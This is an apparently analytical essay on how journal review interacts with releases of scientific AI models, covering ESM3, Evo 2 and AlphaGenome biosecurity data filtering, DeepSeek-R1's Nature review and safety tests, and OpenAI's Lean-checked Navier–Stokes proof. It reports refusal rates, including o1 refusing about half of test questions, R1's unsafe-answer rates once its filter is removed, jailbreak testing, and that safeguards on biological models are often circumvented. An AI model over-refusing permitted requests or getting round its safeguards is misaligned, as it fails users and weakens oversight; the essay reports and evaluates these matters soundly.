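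DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli described the change as strategic. For nine years the laboratory had built teams around single scientific problems, and it now also wants Gemini-based systems that can help with many kinds of research and eventually automate parts of it. Money may have mattered too. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reports that Hassabis's decision to make AlphaFold freely available had caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. Neither outlet reports that a change in publication policy caused the break-up, and a DeepMind spokesperson said many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier.

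Some scientists took the news calmly. Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard whose group did some of the groundwork for AlphaFold, said she would have done the same, since the team had finished what it set out to do. John Moult, who co-founded the CASP contests in which AlphaFold 2 excelled, agreed that DeepMind had met its goal. He warned that related problems remain, such as predicting how proteins change shape as they work, but doubted the break-up would slow the field "because other people are now doing it, too".

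Those people could continue the work because DeepMind had published detailed papers on AlphaFold and eventually released its code. If Isomorphic stopped work on IsoDDE, scientists elsewhere would have little more than a list of scores to aim for.

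## ESM3, Evo 2 and AlphaGenome: biological models released before journal publication

Scientists could use ESM3, Evo 2 and AlphaGenome more than six months before *Science* or *Nature* published the articles on them. Weights for ESM3 and Evo 2 were also online before publication, so a referee who thought either model was dangerous could no longer have kept it from the public. But Google DeepMind withheld AlphaGenome's weights until the day its article came out.

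### What the models do

ESM3 is a protein model from EvolutionaryScale, a start-up whose founders left Meta in 2023. The company trained the largest version on 2.78 billion natural proteins. It hid parts of each protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and known functions, and the model learned to fill them in. A scientist can therefore specify part of a protein, such as the atoms it needs to function, and ask ESM3 to propose the rest.

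Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, used ESM3 to design new versions of green fluorescent protein, which makes some jellyfish glow. They made 88 of the designs in the laboratory. One that was very unlike any known protein glowed, but at a fiftieth of the natural brightness. They gave it back to ESM3 as a starting point, and the next batch included a protein about as bright as natural ones. It shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known fluorescent protein. The 500 million years in the title is an estimate of how long evolution would need to produce a difference that large. The estimate is rough because it comes from a straight line fitted to data on six corals and related animals.

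Evo 2 is a DNA model that the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, built with the chip company NVIDIA and several universities. According to *Foundation models in plant molecular biology*, it has up to 40 billion parameters and was trained on more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. It learned to predict the next letter in a sequence, much as a chatbot's model predicts the next word. This lets it estimate whether a mutation looks out of place and generate new DNA sequences.

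AlphaGenome takes up to a million letters of DNA as input and predicts how changing one of them would affect gene activity. *Dark DNA Unveiled* explains that the model interprets the 98% of the human and mouse genomes that doesn't code for proteins but helps regulate them. DeepMind trained it on large public collections of laboratory measurements. The model beat existing methods on 25 of 26 tests of predicting the effects of DNA variants, according to Clinical Laboratory International (2026).

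### From first use to publication

| Model | First public access | Weights for download | Journal article | Time in use before the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3 | 25 June 2024 | 25 June 2024, small version only | *Science*, 16 January 2025 | 205 days |
| Evo 2 | February 2025 | February 2025 | *Nature*, early March 2026 | Just over a year |
| AlphaGenome | 25 June 2025, online service only | 28 January 2026 | *Nature*, 28 January 2026 | 217 days |

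EvolutionaryScale announced its launch and ESM3 on the same day. The manuscript bears the same date and a note that it had not yet been submitted to bioRxiv, so the model came out slightly before its preprint. *Science* published the article (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2025) online in January and in print on 21 February.

Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026), a post marking the day the model's paper was published in *Nature*, gives February 2025 as the date of the model's release and preprint. AZoLifeSciences' *Evo 2 AI Model Learns Patterns Across DNA of Life* (2026) reported the *Nature* article on 5 March 2026.

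DeepMind opened AlphaGenome as an online service for non-commercial research on 25 June 2025, according to *AlphaGenome AI Model Expands Genomic Research Capabilities*. The journal article followed on 28 January 2026, according to Nature Asia's press summary, *ゲノミクス:AlphaGenomeはDNA変異の影響を予測する* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026) reported the release of the model itself on the same day.

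People used Evo 2 and AlphaGenome heavily before the journal articles appeared. By the time *Nature* published the Evo 2 article, other papers had cited the preprint more than 200 times, and people had downloaded versions of the model over 100,000 times from Hugging Face alone and its training data more than 48,000 times. These figures don't count users, since one person can download a model many times. Some biologists had already adapted Evo 2 to study Alzheimer's disease and farm animals. AlphaGenome's online service had more than 3,000 users and handled about a million requests a day.

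### EvolutionaryScale's risk review

Long before *Science* published the work, EvolutionaryScale had to decide what it could safely release. It wrote a Responsible Development Framework. *ESM3*, the company's paper, summarises the framework in four commitments, none of which gives an outsider the power to stop a release. The company promises to communicate the benefits and risks of its research, evaluate its models before public release, take precautions, and keep government and civil society informed.

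Nicholas Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale described the procedure at the National Academies workshop. The company's staff first test a model on harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks and check how much a precaution, such as leaving out some training data, would reduce the model's abilities. Outside experts then judge whether the model makes harm more likely or easier to cause, and whether the benefits of releasing it outweigh the risks. If they see a need for precautions, the company can filter the training data, release the model in stages, or offer it only through an online service or to partners it has vetted.

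The company gave its experts ESM3-open, the version that scientists can download, and a detailed report on the company's own tests. Hayes and colleagues write that the experts agreed unanimously that the benefits "greatly outweigh any potential risks". They thank the experts in the manuscript but do not name them.

These experts had much better access than many journal referees do, because they could run the model. Roland Dunbrack could not run AlphaFold 3 when he refereed the paper. But EvolutionaryScale chose the experts and, according to Sofroniew, asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks rather than hypothetical ones. He thought this might explain why they agreed so easily.

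The instruction was partly sensible, because people can imagine endless disasters and no test could rule them all out. But it was a poor fit for a release that nobody can reverse. People will still have copies of ESM3-open in ten years and may combine them with tools that didn't exist in 2024. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues note in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that the few existing studies hadn't assessed how risks change when someone combines a biological model with a chatbot or an automated laboratory. An expert who kept to immediate risks might reasonably have left out such combinations.

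Pannu and colleagues argue that developers should test biological models for dangerous abilities before deployment, while they can still add safeguards. EvolutionaryScale did this with ESM3. Pannu and colleagues also note that no third party had yet published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. The ESM3 review hardly counts as one, because only the company has reported the experts' conclusions.

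A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10^23 computing operations. The largest ESM3 model used 1.07 × 10^24 operations, about ten times the threshold. The incoming administration revoked the order in January 2025, the month before Evo 2 came out.

Evo 2 would have been well over the threshold too. A common estimate of training cost is six operations per parameter for each unit of training data, which here means

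6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24

The order only required a report, so it wouldn't have stopped the release. But a government office would at least have learned about the model from a report rather than the press.

### What ESM3-open lost

EvolutionaryScale's main precaution was to remove from the training data viral proteins, other proteins from organisms on the US government's list of dangerous agents and toxins, and sequences that closely resembled either. These 10.6 million sequences made up less than half a percent of the natural proteins in the full training set. The company also removed 9,462 (14%) of the 68,103 keywords that users can enter to describe the protein they want, because these related to viruses or toxins.

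To measure the filter's effect, Hayes and colleagues trained a second model without it, using the same computing power. Both models predicted how mutations would affect proteins, and the researchers scored how well each model's ranking of the mutations matched laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than chance.

| Test | Without the filter | With the filter |
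|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations, viral proteins (28 datasets) | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Effects of mutations, other proteins (189 datasets) | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The filter worked roughly as the company intended, cutting the model's score on viral proteins by over a third while barely changing its score on other proteins. But even the unfiltered model did poorly at this task on viral proteins, and other published methods already did better. The filter had little effect on predictions of viral protein structure, where the accuracy score fell from 0.66 to 0.63.

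Sofroniew acknowledged that many virologists use models like ESM3 to study viruses and develop vaccines, and that the filter makes the model less useful to them. EvolutionaryScale's launch announcement says one of the best uses of its earlier models was a project in which BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted one to proteins from the COVID virus. According to the company, their system flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. A team that wanted to repeat this with ESM3-open would start from a model that had learned almost nothing about viruses.

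Sofroniew called the exclusion from the 2024 release cautious and said the company would consider including such sequences in future models. The manuscript describes the filter only for ESM3-open. EvolutionaryScale offered its larger models through an online service.

Pannu and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations test what a model can do rather than rely on lists of pathogens, which are slow to account for new technology and can give a false sense of security. They would probably have objected to EvolutionaryScale's use of a government list to choose some of the data it removed, but the company also measured the model's abilities afterwards, as they recommend.

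### Evo 2 without animal and plant viruses

The Arc Institute made a similar decision about Evo 2. Its training data left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The institute kept bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria and may one day treat infections that antibiotics can't.

Arc Institute says its tests confirmed that the exclusion makes Evo 2 worse at modelling human viruses. When testers asked the model for proteins of dangerous viruses, Arc says, the results were "effectively random". Arc admits that more capable models will need further work on safety. Vaccine researchers presumably face much the same drawback as they do with ESM3-open.

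The people who assessed Evo 2's safety were also closer to the project than EvolutionaryScale's reviewers were. J. Pannu, presumably the Jaspreet Pannu who led the paper on dangerous capabilities, co-wrote the *Nature* article. It was a good idea to involve such a specialist, and her authorship suggests she did more than give occasional advice. But an author can't also be an independent reviewer, so outsiders still have to rely on the team's own claim that the exclusion was enough.

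Leaving data out has a big advantage over a safeguard like the AlphaFold 3 website's block on viral sequences because it still works after a model is downloaded. If a model never learned much about human viruses, every copy has the same gap. The gap may not last, however. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* reports that researchers have frequently gotten around safeguards of this kind.

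Journals are at a disadvantage because developers must choose the data before they train the model, and referees review it only at the end. A referee who wanted a stricter data filter would be asking the developers to train a new model. This would have been practical for ESM3-open, which took about a four-hundredth of the computing power used to train the largest ESM3. For the full Evo 2, it would have meant repeating one of the largest training runs in biology. In both cases, people who preferred the old version could have kept it.

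### Changes between preprint and article

The clearest difference between the two versions of the ESM3 paper is in the abstract. In June 2024, Hayes and colleagues wrote that language models "can act as evolutionary simulators" to generate functional proteins. In *Science*, *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* says only that models trained on evolutionary data can generate such proteins. The new wording is better because the experiment showed that ESM3 could design a glowing protein, but not that it had retraced how evolution might produce one. Yet the title still describes the model as simulating 500 million years of evolution.

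A referee or editor may well have asked for the more careful sentence, but the authors could also have decided on it themselves. Only the referees' reports or the correspondence with *Science* could show which. The article also adds one author to the June manuscript's list, M. Nemeth, who appears between two people from the Arc Institute, where some of the lab work was done. This might mean the team did more experiments during review.

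Nothing suggests that publication in *Science* changed who could get the model. EvolutionaryScale had chosen its filter, outside experts and non-commercial terms by the day of the launch. When the article appeared, the company opened its online service to more users as a limited free preview, but it didn't announce weights for the larger versions. Those weights matter to anyone who wants to repeat the main experiment, because Hayes and colleagues designed the fluorescent protein with a version of 7 billion parameters, and the open model has 1.4 billion. Other laboratories can still test the protein, because Addgene, a nonprofit that distributes DNA to researchers, supplies the genes for both glowing designs. Hayes and colleagues had already promised this in the June manuscript, so it wasn't a result of publication in *Science* either.

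Review of the article also did not lead to corrections in EvolutionaryScale's announcement. The announcement gives the number of designs in the first experiment as 96, while the manuscript gives 88. It also describes the protein that is 58% similar to the new one as the closest found in nature, but according to the manuscript, that protein is itself a designed variant and the closest natural one is 53% similar. In January 2025, the company added a note about the *Science* article at the top of the page but did not correct either mistake.

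There seems to be a more important error in EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the page from which scientists download the weights. It lists the open model's training set as 2.78 billion natural proteins, but that figure is for the full set, which includes about 203 million antibody sequences that the company left out of the open model. The true number must be nearer 2.6 billion. The difference won't matter to most users, but it could easily mislead someone who works on antibodies.

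Evo 2 gained more new evidence in the year between preprint and article. The preprint included DNA designed to be open in some places and tightly packed in others, which affects whether a cell can use the genes there. The pattern spelled out "ARC" and "EVO2" in Morse code, but the only evidence for this came from other prediction software. Collaborators at the University of Washington have since made the DNA and put it into mouse stem cells. The measured patterns agreed closely with the predicted ones, scoring 0.92 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In a harder test, the goal was to design DNA that would be open in one type of human cell and closed in another, and 4 of 24 designs showed at least a twofold difference.

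In April 2025, the outside critique *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* pointed out that nobody had made any of the genomes Evo 2 had generated and tested them in living cells. Arc later reported that 16 of 285 bacteriophages designed with an adapted version of the model could multiply and stop the growth of their target bacteria. Arc calls the tests of the designed DNA one of its own first priorities after the release and doesn't mention *Nature*'s referees. The referees may still have made the same complaint, and a year is long enough to do new experiments at their request.

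The main claims about Evo 2 hardly changed between the preprint and the *Nature* article, which have the same title. Arc Institute's original announcement, *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains*, quotes an NVIDIA director saying that Evo 2 "generalizes across more known biology than any other model to date". AZoLifeSciences used the same quotation a year later for the *Nature* article.

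Users can learn from new experiments how far to trust Evo 2, but those experiments didn't change the copies people already had. Arc Institute can publish better versions, and it has released a model half the size that its *Evo 2* code page describes as equally good and twice as fast. People may switch to that model because it is cheaper to run. They would have much less reason to switch to a safer but less capable version.

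### AlphaGenome's weights

Of the three models, AlphaGenome comes closest to a case in which a journal could have decided what a developer released. DeepMind withheld the weights for seven months, during which *Nature* could have made their release a condition of publication or, if it had seen a danger, asked DeepMind to keep them private.

DeepMind released AlphaGenome's weights on the day of publication. On the download page, *Access AlphaGenome on Hugging Face*, DeepMind asks users to cite the *Nature* article and links to code for running the model. Scientists therefore didn't have to wait for the code as they had with AlphaFold 3. Both DeepMind and *Nature*'s editors had good reason to avoid another protest letter.

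But the matching dates don't show that the journal required the release, and neither DeepMind nor *Nature* has publicly said that it did. DeepMind may have planned from the start to release the weights with the final paper, as many biologists do, and let people try the model through the online service in the meantime. Springer Nature's code policy doesn't cover weights, so an editor had little basis for demanding them.

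Safety doesn't explain AlphaGenome's seven months of restricted access very well either. DeepMind limited the service to non-commercial research, which suggests that it was protecting its business, as it had with AlphaFold 3. A model of gene regulation in humans and mice also seems less useful for designing a pathogen than one trained on viruses. If DeepMind was concerned about safety, the service let it see what people asked for before it released the model for download, which it couldn't undo. EvolutionaryScale and Arc didn't have that chance with the models they made downloadable at launch.

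*Nature* may still have affected when DeepMind released the weights, even if it never asked for them. If DeepMind had decided to wait for the article to be published, each extra round of review would have made scientists wait longer to run AlphaGenome on their own computers, possibly without the referees knowing.

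## DeepSeek-R1: a language model reviewed after its release

The Chinese company DeepSeek posted the weights of its language model R1 in January 2025, along with a preprint on how it had trained the model. *Nature* published the reviewed article eight months later, on 17 September. By then people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Because anyone could already download the model, *Nature* could only improve what DeepSeek wrote about it, whereas it could have negotiated with DeepMind over AlphaGenome's weights.

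Elizabeth Gibney, who wrote that story for *Nature*, describes R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. NeurIPS reviewers assessed the GPT-3 paper earlier, in 2020, but R1 may well be the first that a leading journal has reviewed. DeepSeek hardly needed the journal article to attract attention, because R1's release had already caused US stocks to fall sharply. It may have wanted the prestige, or a credible answer to people who doubted that it had made such a good model so cheaply.

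### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1 began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. To improve its mathematics and programming, the company used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. For a maths problem, a program gave a reward of 1 if the model's final answer matched the correct one and 0 if it didn't. The model also got a reward for using the right format, but nobody showed it how to solve the problem.

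DeepSeek gives the details in the supplement to its article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets a score that depends on how it compares with the others:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

A is the answer's score, r is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards of the whole group. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones. An older method estimates the expected reward with a second model, usually about as large as the first. DeepSeek's method saves computing power by not using a second model for this.

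Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the paper, notes in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the model learns nothing from a question if all 16 of its answers are wrong. The method therefore works only if the base model can already get some answers right.

DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero in this way, without worked examples. R1-Zero scored 77.9% in mathematics and R1 later scored 79.8%, according to *Nature*'s press release on Nature Asia. The test was the 2024 AIME, on which human competitors averaged 37.8%. But R1-Zero's working mixed English and Chinese, which made it hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek began with a small set of readable examples, added a reward for keeping to one language, and later trained the model on about 800,000 more examples.

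### The question about OpenAI's models

When R1 came out, media reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained it on the output of OpenAI's models. This would have been a shortcut, and it would have undermined the paper's main claim that a model can learn to reason from rewards instead of from other people's examples.

Scientific American reports that during the review, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model had learned from the web, including whatever AI-generated text was already there.

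In the supplement, the DeepSeek-AI Team writes that it trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. But it noticed that some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", and it accepts that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It says it did not intentionally include text from OpenAI's models in the last phase of the base model's training.

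Companies don't usually disclose this kind of information in a launch announcement, so readers learned something from the exchange. But the statement covers only the base model's training. DeepSeek also trained R1 on about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks, some of which it had already used to train another model, DeepSeek-V3. A referee could also have asked where those examples came from.

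Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who refereed the paper, couldn't be completely sure that R1 had not learned from OpenAI's output. But based on other laboratories' attempts to replicate the model, he thought DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without it.

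Those laboratories didn't have to wait for the *Nature* article. Four months before it appeared, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (May 2025) surveyed many open projects, including Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO and Skywork-OR1. Tunstall's best evidence therefore came from what other people had done with the January release. Their work is good evidence that the method works, but it can't show what DeepSeek did. It also doesn't fully remove the doubt about OpenAI, because the training data of any base model trained on the recent web will include some of the same AI-generated answers.

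### The human-like wording

Gibney reports that DeepSeek also toned down its descriptions of the model as if it were a person in response to the referees' comments.

R1 writes out its working before answering, and the working often sounds like someone thinking aloud. One example in the supplement includes the line "Hmm, okay, let me break this down." According to the DeepSeek-AI Team, much of this style came from rewriting R1-Zero's working. Human annotators rewrote some of it in a conversational style, a language model used their versions as a guide to rewrite more, and people checked the results. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person altogether, whereas R1 more often writes "I".

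The company says it had R1 write its working in the first person mainly to make the product more engaging for users, and admits that this may lead them to trust the model too much. It also says that the vivid working mostly reflects its engineers' choices and is not a sign that the model has human-like intelligence. These statements are unusually frank about a product feature, and they give readers reason to be more careful about treating R1's working as a record of its thoughts.

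However, one section of DeepSeek's supplement is still titled "Self-Evolution of DeepSeek-R1-Zero". In it, the team counts words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in the model's working and finds that they became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first and became common only after about 8,000 training steps. DeepSeek interprets these increases as growth in reflective behaviour.

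Kambhampati doubts that such words reveal much about how the model reaches its answers. Since the reward depends on the final answer, training reinforces everything the model wrote on the way to a correct one, including the dead ends. In his view, researchers who reward only the outcome "delude" themselves if they think the model has learned something about the process. If he raised this during the review, DeepSeek kept its interpretation anyway. His objection seems to me a strong argument against reading the word counts as evidence of reflection, but it leaves open whether the longer working helps the model get more answers right, and he doesn't dispute that it does.

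### The safety tests

Gibney reports that DeepSeek also added information about safety after the referees' comments. The dates are consistent with this. The team took some of its comparison scores from HELM, an independent testing site, in April 2025, so it must have written at least that part after the January preprint.

The most useful results come from DeepSeek's own test. Its staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 subjects, such as fraud, self-harm and religious discrimination, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the answers, and its ratings matched those of human judges on more than 95% of a sample. The table shows the share of answers rated unsafe and the share that were refusals.

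| Model | Unsafe | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 9.0% | 50.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 13.8% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the filter | 17.6% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 22.0% | 17.1% |
| R1 without the filter | 25.2% | 5.6% |

The filter is a separate system that DeepSeek runs on its own service. If a user's question contains certain keywords, the filter sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3, which determines whether to withdraw the answer. Someone who downloads R1 gets the model without the filter, so the bottom row applies to them. DeepSeek recommends that developers build a similar filter, but it can't make them.

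DeepSeek's summary of these results is too favorable. The team writes that R1 does "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal activity, but this is true only with the filter, when 6.6% of its answers were unsafe. Without the filter, 28.9% were unsafe, the highest rate of any model tested. A referee could easily have asked DeepSeek to say which version it meant.

On HarmBench, a public test of model safety, R1 scored 89.3 with the filter and 35.0 without it. DeepSeek attributes the weak results to copyright questions, such as requests for the lyrics of a Louis Armstrong song. If that is right, the low score is less alarming, but copyright doesn't explain R1's results on illegal activity in DeepSeek's own test.

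The 28 subjects also don't include a separate one for biological weapons, which OpenAI's system cards now cover at length. DeepSeek's tests measure whether R1 will produce offensive or illegal content more than whether it could help someone cause a disaster.

### What the $294,000 paid for

The supplement also gave R1's training cost for the first time. Gibney doesn't attribute this addition to the referees, so DeepSeek may have volunteered it.

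The company used 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and for about 80 hours to train R1. Preparing the examples took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total was roughly 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

Readers can at least check the cost arithmetic, which contains a small error. The DeepSeek-AI Team says the R1 run took "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours", but four days is 96 hours. Using 96 hours would raise the total only slightly, to about $310,000.

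The figure's omissions matter much more. It excludes the $6 million or so that DeepSeek had spent on the base model, which is roughly twenty times as much. The table of costs also has no entry for earlier experiments on a smaller model, or for researchers' and annotators' salaries. Gibney mentions the $6 million and notes that even the combined sum is far below the tens of millions that people think rival models cost. But the line under her headline says DeepSeek made the model "for $300,000", and many readers presumably remember only that.

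### What the referees could check

The referees could download R1 and run it, which Roland Dunbrack couldn't do with AlphaFold 3. They could repeat DeepSeek's benchmark tests or try their own questions. Kambhampati thought DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by submitting to review, so that others could verify and improve its methods.

To train the model again, even starting from DeepSeek's finished base model, a referee would have needed about $294,000 to rent chips, as well as the training data, which DeepSeek did not publish with the paper.

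Outsiders therefore can't search the data for test questions, but DeepSeek describes how it tried to keep test questions out. It removed any text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution, including about six million texts in mathematics alone. The team admits that the filter can't catch reworded questions and that benchmarks from before 2024 may therefore have leaked into the training data.

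The base model's training data may also have included the questions behind R1's best-known maths score, since the 2024 AIME took place early that year and the data runs to July. DeepSeek tested R1 on more recent competitions as well, which deals with the problem better than any filter.

Kambhampati goes further and argues that no one can tell from a fixed set of problems whether a model reasoned its way to the answers or remembered them. This is a good objection to any single benchmark. It is weaker for problems written after training ended, although a model could still do well on those by recalling similar ones.

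One of the most important comparisons in the peer-reviewed *Nature* article relies on scores that OpenAI, a competitor, published without review. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, slightly above the 79.2% for o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, and this near-tie was a large part of why R1 attracted so much attention. DeepSeek had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China, so it copied o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports.

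### Reading the referees' reports

*Nature* published the referees' reports and DeepSeek's replies with the article. The journal had offered authors this option since 2020. In an editorial on 16 June 2025, Nature (2025) announced that it would do this automatically for every research paper submitted from that day on and later published. Referees stay anonymous unless they decide otherwise.

DeepSeek probably submitted its paper before the new rule, since the article came out only three months later. If so, the company could have kept the exchange private but agreed to make it public.

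The published referee reports help readers most when a company would rather not discuss something. DeepSeek didn't respond when Science News asked it for comment, but its researchers had to answer the referees about OpenAI's models to get the paper accepted. Anyone can now read that answer and judge whether it addresses the question. The reports can also show whether a referee asked for a particular change, which readers of ESM3's preprint and article could only guess.

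The policy doesn't cover papers that *Nature* rejects or that authors withdraw. The published reports therefore come from the companies most willing to cooperate, and may make journals look more persuasive than they are.

### The case for review and a later critique

Tunstall called the review of R1 "a very welcome precedent". He argued that unless companies share much of this process publicly, it is very hard to judge whether their systems pose risks. Sun said that rigorous review helps verify that a model is valid and useful, and that other firms should have their models reviewed too.

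The safety results are the best support for Tunstall's argument. A developer building a product on R1 should know that a quarter of its answers to DeepSeek's test questions were unsafe without the filter. But many developers downloaded the model months before *Nature* published this.

A researcher in AI governance later criticized the paper in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* and gave the reasons in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post for Springer Nature's research community. The critic admires DeepSeek's technical work but thinks the paper discloses too little about its data. The main article describes the training data in a single sentence, and the supplement doesn't cover bias or copyright.

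DeepSeek names some of its data sources, including 5,151 programming problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, a similar site, so the critic overstates slightly in saying that this information is absent. But DeepSeek discloses little more about the source of the base model's 14.8 trillion tokens than "plain web pages and e-books."

Researchers at Stanford CRFM reached a similar conclusion. Their *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes that description but still gives the company 0 for explaining how it acquires data. It also quotes a DeepSeek statement that the company gets proprietary datasets from outside providers. The two statements are compatible if those datasets were e-books, or if DeepSeek used them for something else, but the company hasn't made this clear.

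The critic's second complaint is that all the safety testing was static, so it couldn't find what malicious users would discover by attacking the model. DeepSeek did test R1 against jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. But the complaint is still partly right, because DeepSeek built those tests from the same fixed set of questions, which can't reproduce the way a determined attacker changes tactics after each failure.

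The critic also objects that DeepSeek never discusses who is responsible when the model produces something harmful. This matters, but it is mostly a question for lawmakers, and a referee who knows about reinforcement learning is no better placed than others to answer it. The proposed standard form, on which developers would record where their data came from and how they cleaned it, seems more practical. An editor could require one before accepting a paper, even if the developer had released the model long before.

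Sun hoped other firms would follow DeepSeek, but the leading American companies have not changed how they launch their models. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic introduced GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 with system cards they published themselves. Reviewing a closed model would take more arranging than reviewing R1 did, because the company would have to give the referees private access. OpenAI already gives such access to outside groups that test its models before release, so it could presumably do the same for a journal's referees.

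## OpenAI's mathematics and Anthropic's enzyme: discoveries announced by the company

In September and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced scientific discoveries that their models had made or helped to make. OpenAI hasn't released the model behind its mathematics, whereas DeepSeek's referees could download R1 and try it. Outsiders can still check OpenAI's results, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what produced it, and OpenAI published many of its proofs in a form that a computer can check. Anthropic's finding, an unusual enzyme system in viruses, is much harder to check without a laboratory.

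### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years mathematicians have tried to find out whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. A real fluid can't do this, so a singularity would show that the equations sometimes stop describing the fluid. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million.

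OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model solved the problem together in about 88 hours. They found a vortex that spirals inward, getting thinner and faster, while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. OpenAI published the Lean code and a 166-page paper. Its executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

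The outside force makes the result less impressive to some mathematicians. The official problem has four versions, and OpenAI says it settled C and D, the two that require proof of a breakdown. But as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out, most people who talk about the Navier–Stokes problem mean a fluid with no outside force, and the proof doesn't cover that case. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, says the proof is apparently eligible for the prize, but only through a controversial loophole. But Charles Fefferman, the Princeton mathematician who wrote the official description, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

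The Clay Institute considers a solution for the prize only after an approved academic outlet has published it, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. The solution must then survive at least two years of scrutiny and win broad acceptance. OpenAI says it won't claim the money, which removes one of the few practical reasons to send the proof to a journal.

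### What a Lean check guarantees

A written proof leaves out many steps that experts can fill in. To check it in Lean, a person or a model has to define every object in the theorem precisely, such as a smooth flow, state the theorem in those terms, and then write out the proof with the missing steps included. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, tests whether each step follows from the definitions, the basic axioms of mathematics and results that Lean has already accepted. It rejects the proof if any step fails, and it doesn't miss errors through lapses in concentration, as a human referee can.

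A proof that passes the kernel still needs other checks. In *What are all the checks in Mathlib*, a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) lists several. The proof must not use "sorry", a command that lets a programmer leave a gap and carry on, or assume any unusual axioms. Lean must also have recorded the theorem, and the recorded theorem must be the expected one. A computer can do most of this, but a person has to decide whether the Lean statement means what mathematicians intended.

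This is easy to get wrong. Suppose a Lean file states that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square. Lean will accept a proof, because there are no such numbers and therefore no exceptions. A mistake in a long list of assumptions about a fluid could make a theorem just as empty and be much harder to spot. Still, checking the final statement and the definitions behind it is usually far less work than checking a 166-page argument line by line.

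On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match the paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) focuses on Lemma 8.6, an intermediate result. There the Lean code proves a weaker statement than the paper does, and proves it differently. The team needed two weeks of detailed checking to notice the mismatch, and OpenAI has confirmed it, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*.

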